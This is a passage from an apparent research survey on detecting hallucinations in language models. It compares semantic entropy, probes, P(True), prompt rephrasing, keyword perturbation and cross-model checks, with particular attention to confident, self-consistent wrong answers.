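The strictest FPR limits are hard to test on a 200-item dataset because each test portion has only 40 answers. If 20 of them are correct, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 5%, so limits of 1% and 3% both allow no false alarms. The result then depends on the one correct answer with the highest score.

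### Why semantic entropy scores lower than in its founding studies

Farquhar and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy averaged 0.60 over all datasets and the four main models, and it never exceeded 0.63 for GPT-5.4. The newer studies differ from the original in their number of samples, method of comparing answers, tasks and models.

**Number of samples.** The number of samples cannot fully explain the different results. Li and colleagues drew five samples. Pawar and colleagues drew at least ten, as Farquhar and colleagues did, but their results were no better than Li and colleagues'.

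Both studies applied several scores to the same samples, and their results show that how a detector compares the answers matters. On mathematics in OpenHalDet, word overlap had an average AUROC of 0.74 and semantic entropy only 0.56. Word overlap may also reflect the length or format of the samples, but the samples evidently contained a useful signal that semantic entropy did not capture.

One cause may be the way OpenHalDet weights samples. It converts the log-likelihood of each whole sample into a weight, apparently without dividing by length. Suppose five long solutions reach five different answers and have log-probabilities of −20, −25, −30, −35 and −40. The first gets over 99% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.04, whereas weighting the samples equally would give 1.61.

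Pawar and colleagues' clusters have a different problem. Replacing them with degrees of similarity raised AUROC from about 0.5 to at least 0.75 on two GPT-5.4 tasks, as described earlier, but by at most 0.07 on the other five. The similarity threshold also matters. For GPT-4.1-mini on the cheques, entropy based on clusters reached 0.64 with the best threshold, but at most 0.50 with the one the researchers had chosen in advance. Picking the best threshold afterwards makes the method look better than it is, but the difference is large.

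**Tasks.** In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy averaged 0.73 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on summaries. TriviaQA has short questions that models answer from memory, like most of the original tests. Two other datasets appear in both studies, but the tasks differed. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany the SQuAD questions, while Li and colleagues supplied them. Li and colleagues also asked the models to solve arithmetic problems step by step, while the original study used sentence-length answers. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy averaged 0.61 on SQuAD and 0.59 on the arithmetic problems. The task therefore affects performance, but these results cannot separate the effects of the question's subject, the answer's length and the presence of a passage.

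The performance of semantic entropy also depends on the model that writes the answers. On the same ambiguous questions, with the same clustering method, its AUROC was 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.71 for GPT-5.1.

Post-training is a plausible reason. *BODHI* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers put more of their samples in the largest semantic cluster, and have lower semantic entropy, than models trained to imitate another model's output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds a similar loss of variety in story writing for instruction-tuned models compared with their base versions.

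Instruction-tuned models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary at the same temperature. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), two models answered a survey question about their occupation 200 times at temperature 1. The entropy of the answers was 3.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Lower entropy would hurt detection mainly because more wrong answers would have zero entropy, tying them with correct ones. None of these three papers tested whether this happens on factual questions. The original experiments also used chat models, so instruction tuning alone cannot explain the decline, although heavier reinforcement learning might.

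The evidence shows that the comparison method, the task and the model each change the result, but not how much each contributes to the fall from 0.79. Separating their effects fully would require running old and new models on the same questions with the original clustering and weighting.

### Low-resource languages

Most of these tests use English, where models have the most training text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) tested probes, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on four Mistral and Llama models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models answered questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and, in every language except Urdu, multiple-choice questions from science and the humanities.

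On capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a probe trained separately for each language fell less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors' performance declines much less than the models' accuracy. Probes also did better than the two sampling methods in every language, though only the probes were trained on labelled answers.

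The conclusion is less convincing for the multiple-choice questions. Datta and colleagues compare percentage falls in accuracy and AUROC, but chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5 and, with four options, an accuracy of 25%. On humanities questions in Bengali, accuracy fell from 66% to about 42% and AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.62, so both lost nearly 60% of their margin above chance.

Labels were also less reliable outside English. On the factual questions, a program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference text. The program's labels agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. The extra labelling errors could account for part of the fall in AUROC.

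Probes trained only on English transferred poorly. On capitals, a probe that reads attention scores averaged 0.80 in English but about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, barely better than chance. Training on answers from all five languages raised the Bengali and Urdu scores to 0.71 and 0.67, close to the results of training on each language separately. A team using a probe in Urdu would therefore need labelled answers in Urdu.

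## Wrong answers given confidently and consistently

The models in cases A and B never change their answers, so every score based on the spread of the samples is the same for both, although one model is right and the other is wrong. The general argument behind this needs only two premises:

1. The score depends only on the probabilities of the model's different answers, whatever those answers are.
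2. For two questions these probabilities are the same, but the model's main answer is true for one question and false for the other.

The two answers must then get the same score. If the detector estimates the probabilities from random samples, the scores can differ by chance, but any threshold will flag the true answer as often as the false one.

### What the argument rules out

No score of this kind can be right about every question. It can still do better than chance, because certain answers may be true more often than uncertain ones. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with these results:

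| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten samples agree | 90 | 10 |
| The samples disagree | 40 | 60 |

A detector that flags every disagreement catches 60 of the 70 errors and has an AUROC of 0.77. The other 10 errors get the same score as the 90 correct answers, so no threshold can separate them.

The second premise requires equal probabilities, and even small differences can help a detector. Suppose a model gives its correct answers a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95. Ten samples would all agree about 90% of the time when the answer is correct and 60% when it is wrong, so a detector that flags any disagreement would have an AUROC of 0.65.

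The first premise does not apply to P(True) or probes. P(True) comes from a new prompt about the answer, and a probe uses hidden states, which can differ even when the output probabilities are the same. But the earlier example of Australia moving its capital still applies to both, because the hidden states would also stay the same. A detector that uses only the model therefore cannot guarantee a correct verdict. How much this matters in practice depends on how many errors resemble case B.

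### Self-consistent errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which the greedy answer is wrong and all fifteen sampled answers share its meaning. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

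A stable count does not mean that larger models get the same questions wrong. A larger model could learn the right answer to some questions while becoming certain of a wrong answer to others. It could also turn inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones by putting more probability on one wrong answer. If that answer's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance that fifteen samples all give it rises from 21% to 86%. The counts do not distinguish between these possibilities. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may cause self-consistent errors, but they leave both ideas for future experiments.

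Whatever the cause, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

### Detector scores for each type of error

Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model. For each model and dataset, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. The number of wrong answers was the same in both sets, as was the number of correct ones. The researchers left out refusals and used Llama 3.1 70B to judge the answers against references. They checked 300 labels by hand and disagreed with one.

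The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, followed by averages over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Llama, self-consistent | Llama, inconsistent | Average, self-consistent | Average, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
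| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. If all of these errors had scored zero, they could at best have tied with correct answers, and AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5. Two of the eight AUROC values were 0.52 and 0.54, so some of the errors must have scored above zero, possibly because the ten samples used for scoring were separate from the fifteen used to classify the errors.

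The other detectors played no part in the selection, so their lower scores are more informative. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.46, so self-consistent errors tended to have slightly higher token probabilities than correct answers.

The probes did best on self-consistent errors. The correct answers in the test included some that the model gave inconsistently, so a score that measured only consistency would have had an AUROC of 0.5 or less. The probes' average of 0.81 suggests that they use something other than consistency in the hidden states. They could be using features of the questions, but probes trained on the other dataset still averaged 0.75, which a shortcut specific to one dataset would not explain. Every detector still lost accuracy on these errors, and Tan and colleagues propose adding a probe on a second model to address this.

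### How the mix of errors changes AUROC

A single AUROC combines both types of error in the same kind of weighted average as for refusals. If $c$ is the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent,

$$\text{AUROC} = c\,A_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

where each $A$ compares one type of error with the same set of correct answers. With the values for semantic entropy on SciQ, 0.46 and 0.88, the overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if 20% of the errors were self-consistent and about 0.63 if 60% were. These figures are approximate because Tan and colleagues built two separate test sets, which may contain different correct answers. For the probes the formula is less suitable still, since each type of error had its own trained probe.

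The share of errors that are self-consistent can also determine which detector scores higher. P(True)'s AUROC drops less than semantic entropy's on self-consistent errors, so the two would tie when about 42% of the errors were self-consistent. Semantic entropy would have the higher AUROC below that share, and P(True) above it. Two studies could therefore rank these detectors differently on the same topic only because their models make different kinds of mistakes.

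A better model can also make a detector look worse. For example, a small model might make 400 errors on 1,000 questions, 80 of them self-consistent, while a larger model also makes 80 self-consistent errors but only 53 others. The share of self-consistent errors rises from 20% to 60%, so the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.63 if its performance on each type of error stays the same. The larger model's users see only a third as many errors, although most of those are hard to detect.

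### A ceiling for semantic entropy

Count-based semantic entropy is zero whenever all samples fall into one cluster. Suppose this happens for a share $a$ of the wrong answers and a share $b$ of the correct ones. The pairs are then of four kinds:

| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | One cluster | $ab$ | ½ |
| One cluster | Several clusters | $a(1-b)$ | 0 |
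| Several clusters | One cluster | $(1-a)b$ | 1 |
| Several clusters | Several clusters | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | At most 1 |

Adding up the credit gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-a) + \frac{ab}{2}$$

The limit of $1 - a/2$ for scores that are often zero applies when every correct answer also forms one cluster. If some correct answers form several clusters, the limit is lower, because single-cluster errors get lower uncertainty scores than those correct answers instead of tying with them.

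In the study by Pawar and colleagues, $a$ was 39% on the ambiguous questions and 99% on the financial summaries. The ceiling for these two values depends on $b$:

| Share of correct answers with one cluster | Ceiling when $a$ = 39% | Ceiling when $a$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.505 |
| 80% | 0.766 | 0.406 |
| 50% | 0.708 | 0.258 |

AUROC reaches the ceiling only if entropy perfectly ranks the answers with several clusters. If entropy ranked those answers at random, AUROC would be $\tfrac{1}{2} + (b-a)/2$. Semantic entropy can therefore be useful even when many wrong answers form single clusters, as long as correct answers do so more often ($b > a$).

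Pawar and colleagues do not name the model behind these percentages, but it was probably GPT-4.1-mini, which produced their primary results. Among answers with a single cluster, the median TopK score, which measures token uncertainty across samples, was higher for hallucinations on every dataset except SQuAD. Of their four models, only GPT-4.1-mini had a TopK AUROC below 0.5 on SQuAD.

If that is right, the formula gives GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC of 0.504 on the financial summaries only if about 99% or more of the correct summaries formed one cluster too. Pawar and colleagues had filled the source texts with similar names and nearby figures, and their clustering can merge summaries that differ only in such details. The 99% therefore doesn't show that the model repeated the same mistake in nearly every case, so it isn't a rate of self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' sense.

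Token probabilities help detect only some of the single-cluster errors. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these errors had a TopK score below the median for correct answers with a single cluster, compared with about 50% expected if the score were unrelated to correctness.

Sampling at a higher temperature is not a general solution either. On questions that combine several facts, it improved the stacked classifier and reduced the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster from 89% to 79%. On the ambiguous questions, however, the classifier did best at the temperature where single clusters were most common. More variation helps only if it appears mainly in wrong answers.

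### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can be certain of a wrong answer because it has learned a falsehood. It can also have the right answer available and still give a wrong one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors with a procedure that the *HACK* study by Simhi and colleagues also used:

1. Ask a question with three worked examples, taking one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six match the reference.
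2. Ask the question again with a different introduction and one worked example, and keep the cases where the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

The three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. The models were versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, and the questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

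The choice of introduction affects how to interpret a confident wrong answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one introduction imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only needed to pass, with Bob, the weaker student, giving the answers. A model could respond to the second introduction by playing a weak student, so a confident wrong answer might not mean that the model failed to use what it knew.

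The *HACK* study reduces this concern by adding plainer introductions, including some that ask for accurate answers. With these introductions, the models still wrongly answered 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they knew, and 8% to 12% of the Natural Questions they knew. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the introduction asked for truthful and accurate responses. The number of worked examples also dropped from three to one when the introduction changed, which may have caused some of these errors.

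*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10% to 40% of errors were above the certainty threshold, and *HACK* found 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The *HACK* figures imply that Mistral 7B made high-certainty errors on roughly 4% of the known questions in Natural Questions when certainty was measured by token probability, and on 2% when it was measured by semantic entropy.

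These percentages depend on how the researchers defined "certain". Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they chose the threshold that minimised the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones. The share of errors above it is therefore the miss rate of an uncertainty detector at that threshold, and any imperfect detector would miss some errors. Other results show that a slightly stricter threshold would not solve the problem. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made its errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion one, or slightly more.

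Simhi and colleagues also argue that these errors are not random noise, because they recur under different introductions. They measured the overlap between two introductions as the number of questions the model got wrong with certainty under both, divided by the number it got wrong with certainty under either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so chance is a poor explanation. But the comparison does not prove that high-certainty errors form a separate category. If a model's certainty about a question changes little between introductions, any group of errors selected by certainty will overlap more than a random one.

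The test only establishes that the models answered correctly under one prompt, which doesn't prove that they "knew" the answers. Simhi and colleagues checked this in *HACK* with steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it answers. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers and added it to the model's states in selected places. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. Steering adds no facts about the particular question, so the difference supports the idea that the correct answers to the first group of questions were more available inside the model, although most of the errors in that group remained.

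The same study measured how many of the high-certainty errors each mitigation method could catch. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on these, partly because these errors were selected for their certainty. Probes' performance dropped less, and a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty errors did best, although it improved on the other methods by only 1% to 5%.

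Two models can therefore both look like case B for different reasons. One has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, while the other answers Canberra to a plain question but Sydney when the question follows a particular introduction. Ten samples from the prompt with that introduction give both models a semantic entropy of zero. Cheang and colleagues described a related problem, associated errors, which also come from what a model has stored, but they did not require that the model could give the right answer.

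### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 models that wrote about a wide range of topics. The study used Claude to split each answer into claims and check them by searching the web, and counted unsupported claims as fabrications. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 50% of the claims that directly followed a fabrication and 29% of those that directly followed a supported claim. The ratio of these rates rose with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the largest.

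Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first fabrication in an answer with that of the fabrications directly following it. Each prompt had 25 sampled answers. A natural language inference model classified each sample as entailing a claim, contradicting it or being neutral towards it, and these three classes served as the clusters.

| Qwen3 model | First fabrication | Follow-on fabrications | Difference | Follow-on fabrications per first one |
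|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% | 6.0 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% | 3.7 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% | 3.0 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% | 2.2 |

Follow-on fabrications outnumbered first ones by nearly four to one overall (10,900 to 2,858), but the ratio was lower in larger models. A detector that works best on first fabrications would therefore miss many false claims, though fewer per answer in larger models.

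Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to how models generate text. At the first fabrication, the model is uncertain and picks one of several possible tokens. That token then becomes part of the text, and later claims only have to fit with it. Consistent with this account, token entropy rose sharply at the first fabrication, but half of the increase disappeared in less than one token. Disagreement with a larger Qwen3 model also rose, and one measure of it took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half.

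Chakrabarti calls that measure risk and defines it as the spread of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities. A detector that uses only the first model's probabilities cannot calculate risk, because changing the comparison model would change the risk but not the detector's score. This is another form of the argument from identical distributions, and it has the same limitation. Entropy and risk rose together at the first fabrication, so a detector could still pick up a related signal there without a second model.

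The explanation fits token entropy better than semantic entropy. The 25 samples are separate answers to the original prompt, so they don't contain the first fabrication and needn't be consistent with it. Another possible cause is the treatment of neutral verdicts. If a model invents a minor detail that none of the other answers mentions, all 25 verdicts are neutral and the entropy is zero, the same as if all 25 answers supported the detail. If 20 supported it and 5 contradicted it, the entropy would be 0.50. Some follow-on fabrications may therefore have scored low because they were too specific to appear in other answers, rather than because the model repeated them confidently. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant would give such a detail a high score, since no other sample supports it.

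Chakrabarti also tried to prevent follow-on fabrications by reducing the risk in the text between two consecutive false claims, with the larger model running alongside. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications, depending on the model and the strength of the intervention. However, the experiment included only cases where the original second claim was false, so regenerating the text without the intervention would also have replaced some of those claims with true ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, whose claims after a fabrication were true about half the time, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of second fabrications. The result is therefore weak evidence that risk causes the second fabrication.

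The lower semantic entropy of follow-on fabrications does not show how much worse detection becomes. The study compares average scores for fabrications and reports no AUROC, which would also depend on the scores of supported claims. Follow-on fabrications always come later in an answer than the first one. If supported claims at the same positions also have lower entropy, the detector could distinguish true claims from false ones as accurately there as at the start.

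## Checking with rephrased questions or another model

More samples cannot separate case B from case A, so a detector needs another signal that tends to differ between right answers and repeated wrong ones. Researchers have looked for one by changing the question, comparing the answer with other models' answers, and reading another model's hidden states.

### Asking the question in other words

An early version of this check comes from *SAC3*. In its example, a model denies every time that 3691 is a prime number, but answers correctly when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. The method has a language model write $k$ equivalent questions, draws $n$ answers to each, and computes the share that conflict with the original answer:

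$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\bigl((q_0, a_0), (q_j, a_{ji})\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is 0 if the two question-answer pairs mean the same thing and 1 otherwise. The method compares pairs because "no" to one question can mean the same thing as "yes" to another. The full version adds the same scores for a second model's answers to the original and rephrased questions.

On two sets of open-ended questions, SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, 0.14 and 0.07 higher than checking only sampled answers to the original question. Its AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97 on two yes-or-no sets are harder to interpret. One of these sets asks whether numbers are prime. All of the numbers are, and every wrong answer is a prewritten "no", so a program that flagged every "no" would score perfectly.

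Kim and colleagues (October 2026) took TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and asked them again with equivalent phrasings, different instructions and different sampling settings. An error is called *recoverable* here (their term is "semantic illusion") if any of these attempts produces the right answer, and *persistent* (their term is "confabulation") if every attempt produces a wrong answer stated without doubt. With ten phrasings and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were persistent. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut the persistent share to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions.

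The recoverable share probably overstates what the models know, since one lucky guess is enough to make an error count as recoverable. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each of ten independent attempts would get at least one right answer about 40% of the time. Testing more phrasings can only move errors from persistent to recoverable, so the persistent share is an upper bound, although the labels changed little after about ten phrasings.

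Even for questions with recoverable errors, Gemma answered the median question correctly for only 17% of its phrasings, and Llama for 13%. At 13%, three independent phrasings would produce at least one right answer about a third of the time, and ten would about three quarters of the time. A consistency check can still detect an error without a right answer, because two different wrong answers also conflict.

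Some confident errors persist when the prompt changes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 course participants wrote their own prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 50% of the questions for at least one participant and on 28% for every participant who tested them. Only 2.5 participants on average tested each question, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

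For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options is an even simpler change. In a smaller test with 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content under all three orderings for only 56% of the questions. Some of the agreement between its samples therefore came from the position of the options.

Rephrasing can also cause false alarms. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take questions that other models had answered correctly and write equivalent paraphrases that lead those models to wrong answers. A check that used such a paraphrase would flag a correct answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, uncertainty-based detectors track an answer's consistency across prompts more than its correctness.

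### Removing a keyword

A detector can also remove part of a question instead of rephrasing it. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that some errors arise because one phrase in the question is strongly associated with the wrong answer. In their example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The All-Stars condition rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

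The method measures how far each keyword supports the chosen answer over an alternative:

$$m(x) = \ell(\text{chosen} \mid x) - \ell(\text{alternative} \mid x), \qquad u_k = m(x) - m(x \setminus k)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and $x \setminus k$ is the question with keyword $k$ neutralised, meaning that its numerical representation is replaced with an average one. Suppose $\ell$ is −0.4 for Clapton and −1.0 for Stewart, and neutralising the record label changes these to −1.1 and −0.7. The margin $m$ falls from 0.6 to −0.4, so the keyword's effect is 1.0.

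A large effect does not by itself indicate an error, since the average size of the effect was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The method therefore removes the influential keyword and repeats the measurement on the rest of the question. If the original answer was wrong, the model's preference should shift to the right answer, and the keyword supporting that answer should become influential. If the original answer was right, the model should mostly become undecided. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines the measurements from both rounds.

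The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. In ScientistQA, the model chooses between two scientists. The "known" subset contains questions for which a separate test showed that the model had the relevant facts. The last row gives the share of errors that Tong and colleagues attribute to a distracting association.

| | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
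| Keyword perturbation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SAPLMA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Errors from distraction | 57% | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |

They sort the remaining errors into three classes: the model lacks the fact, has learned a false one, or shifts between lines of reasoning. On TriviaQA, 48% of the errors came from false knowledge and 37% from missing knowledge. They expect keyword perturbation to work best on errors caused by distraction, external evidence on those caused by false knowledge, and uncertainty scores on those caused by shifting reasoning.

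The TriviaQA result does not fit this account, because perturbation had its highest AUROC there even though distraction caused only 11% of the errors. The classifier must also be using something else, perhaps how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternative. Better evidence that associations can sway answers comes from an experiment that trained three models further on facts about invented people. Repeating one association more often shifted later answers towards it, strongly in Ministral 3 but only slightly in Llama 3.2.

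The detector also needs more than the other methods, namely white-box access, labelled training data and, in its main form, an alternative answer. On ScientistQA, each question includes both candidate answers, so the alternative to a wrong answer is always the right one. On GSM8K and DROP, a language model has to write the alternative. In case B, the method could compare Sydney with Canberra only if it were first given Canberra as the alternative. A classifier trained only on scientists transferred well to athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.61 for SAPLMA, but those questions used the same two-candidate format.

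### Comparing answers from several models

A different model may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how much a model's $n$ answers $a_k$ differ from each other, and how much they differ from the answers $b^{(i)}_j$ of $m$ comparison models:

$$W = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(a_k, a_j), \qquad B = 1 - \frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s\bigl(a_k, b^{(i)}_j\bigr)$$

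The similarity $s$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning. They call $W$ aleatoric uncertainty and $B - W$ epistemic uncertainty, and add the two to get the total:

$$\text{total} = W + (B - W) = B$$

The within-model term cancels, so the total is simply the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and the comparison answers. If all the comparison models answer Canberra, and different cities have a similarity of 0, the three cases score as follows:

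| Case | Within the model, $W$ | Excess between models, $B - W$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.54 | −0.14 | 0.40 |

This score does separate case A from case B. But if the comparison models all answered Sydney, the score would be 1 for the right answer in case A and 0 for the wrong answer in case B.

In their main experiments, Hamidieh and colleagues ran five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on the first 100 prompts of each of ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five, so that both sets had ten answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models for six of the tasks.

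| Task | Within the model | Excess between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The two largest gains were on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and CoQA. The HotpotQA gain is more convincing because the models answered 93% to 97% of CoQA questions correctly, so each CoQA AUROC depends on only three to seven wrong answers. With all tasks and models pooled, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model disagreement, wrong answers had a significantly higher excess than right ones, so the comparison picks up some confident errors.

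More samples from the same model did not achieve this. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 samples from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.89.

The method works best when correct answers agree with each other and wrong ones differ. It helps little on TruthfulQA, where several different answers can be acceptable. It can also penalise a model for being more accurate than the others. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when the other models' answers were included. But its AUROC also fell on Natural Questions, where it was not the most accurate, so weaker comparison models cannot be the only cause.

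### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues avoid generating extra answers. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score combines this probe's output $s_V$ with the output $s_M$ of an ordinary probe on the first model:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate labelled answers. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. On inconsistent errors, the gain was smaller, from 0.91 to 0.94 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

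The effect of the verifier's size helps explain the gain. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.825 for Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ.

| Verifier | Chosen $\lambda$ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The two small verifiers were slightly worse than the first model's own probe, but combining the probes still improved results by 0.01 to 0.02. Either the small models provide different information, or averaging two imperfect probes cancels some of their noise. The large verifiers did well alone, and adding the first model's hidden states barely helped.

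In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) also train a probe on a model that did not write the answer, but for a different task. Their "observer" model reads a source document, a question and a response, and the probe predicts whether the response contains anything the document does not support. If the document wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer "Sydney" would count as supported.

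The probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response. Trained on about 15,000 labelled responses, it reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, using observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same observers directly whether the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried just one prompt. A single probe worked for responses from six models, including GPT-4, because it needs only their text. Leaving a model's responses out of training changed AUROC by at most about 0.02.

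Good performance on this task does not carry over to judging truth, or vice versa. Probes trained without documents to predict whether answers to questions were correct reached only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, although they also differed in other ways. Tan and colleagues' verifier is an earlier example of a probe on a separate model, although Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of none.

### Whether models make different mistakes

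All these comparisons between models depend on the second model not repeating the first one's error. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Other studies find much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices would agree 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

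The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly, and it counts only cases where Llama repeated the error in every sample. Suppose Llama was wrong on 25% of these questions, gave Qwen's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeated it in every sample in 64% of those. The overlap would then be 9.6%, even though the two models agreed on most of their joint errors. Multiple-choice questions also have fewer possible wrong answers than the free-answer questions in Tan and colleagues' study.

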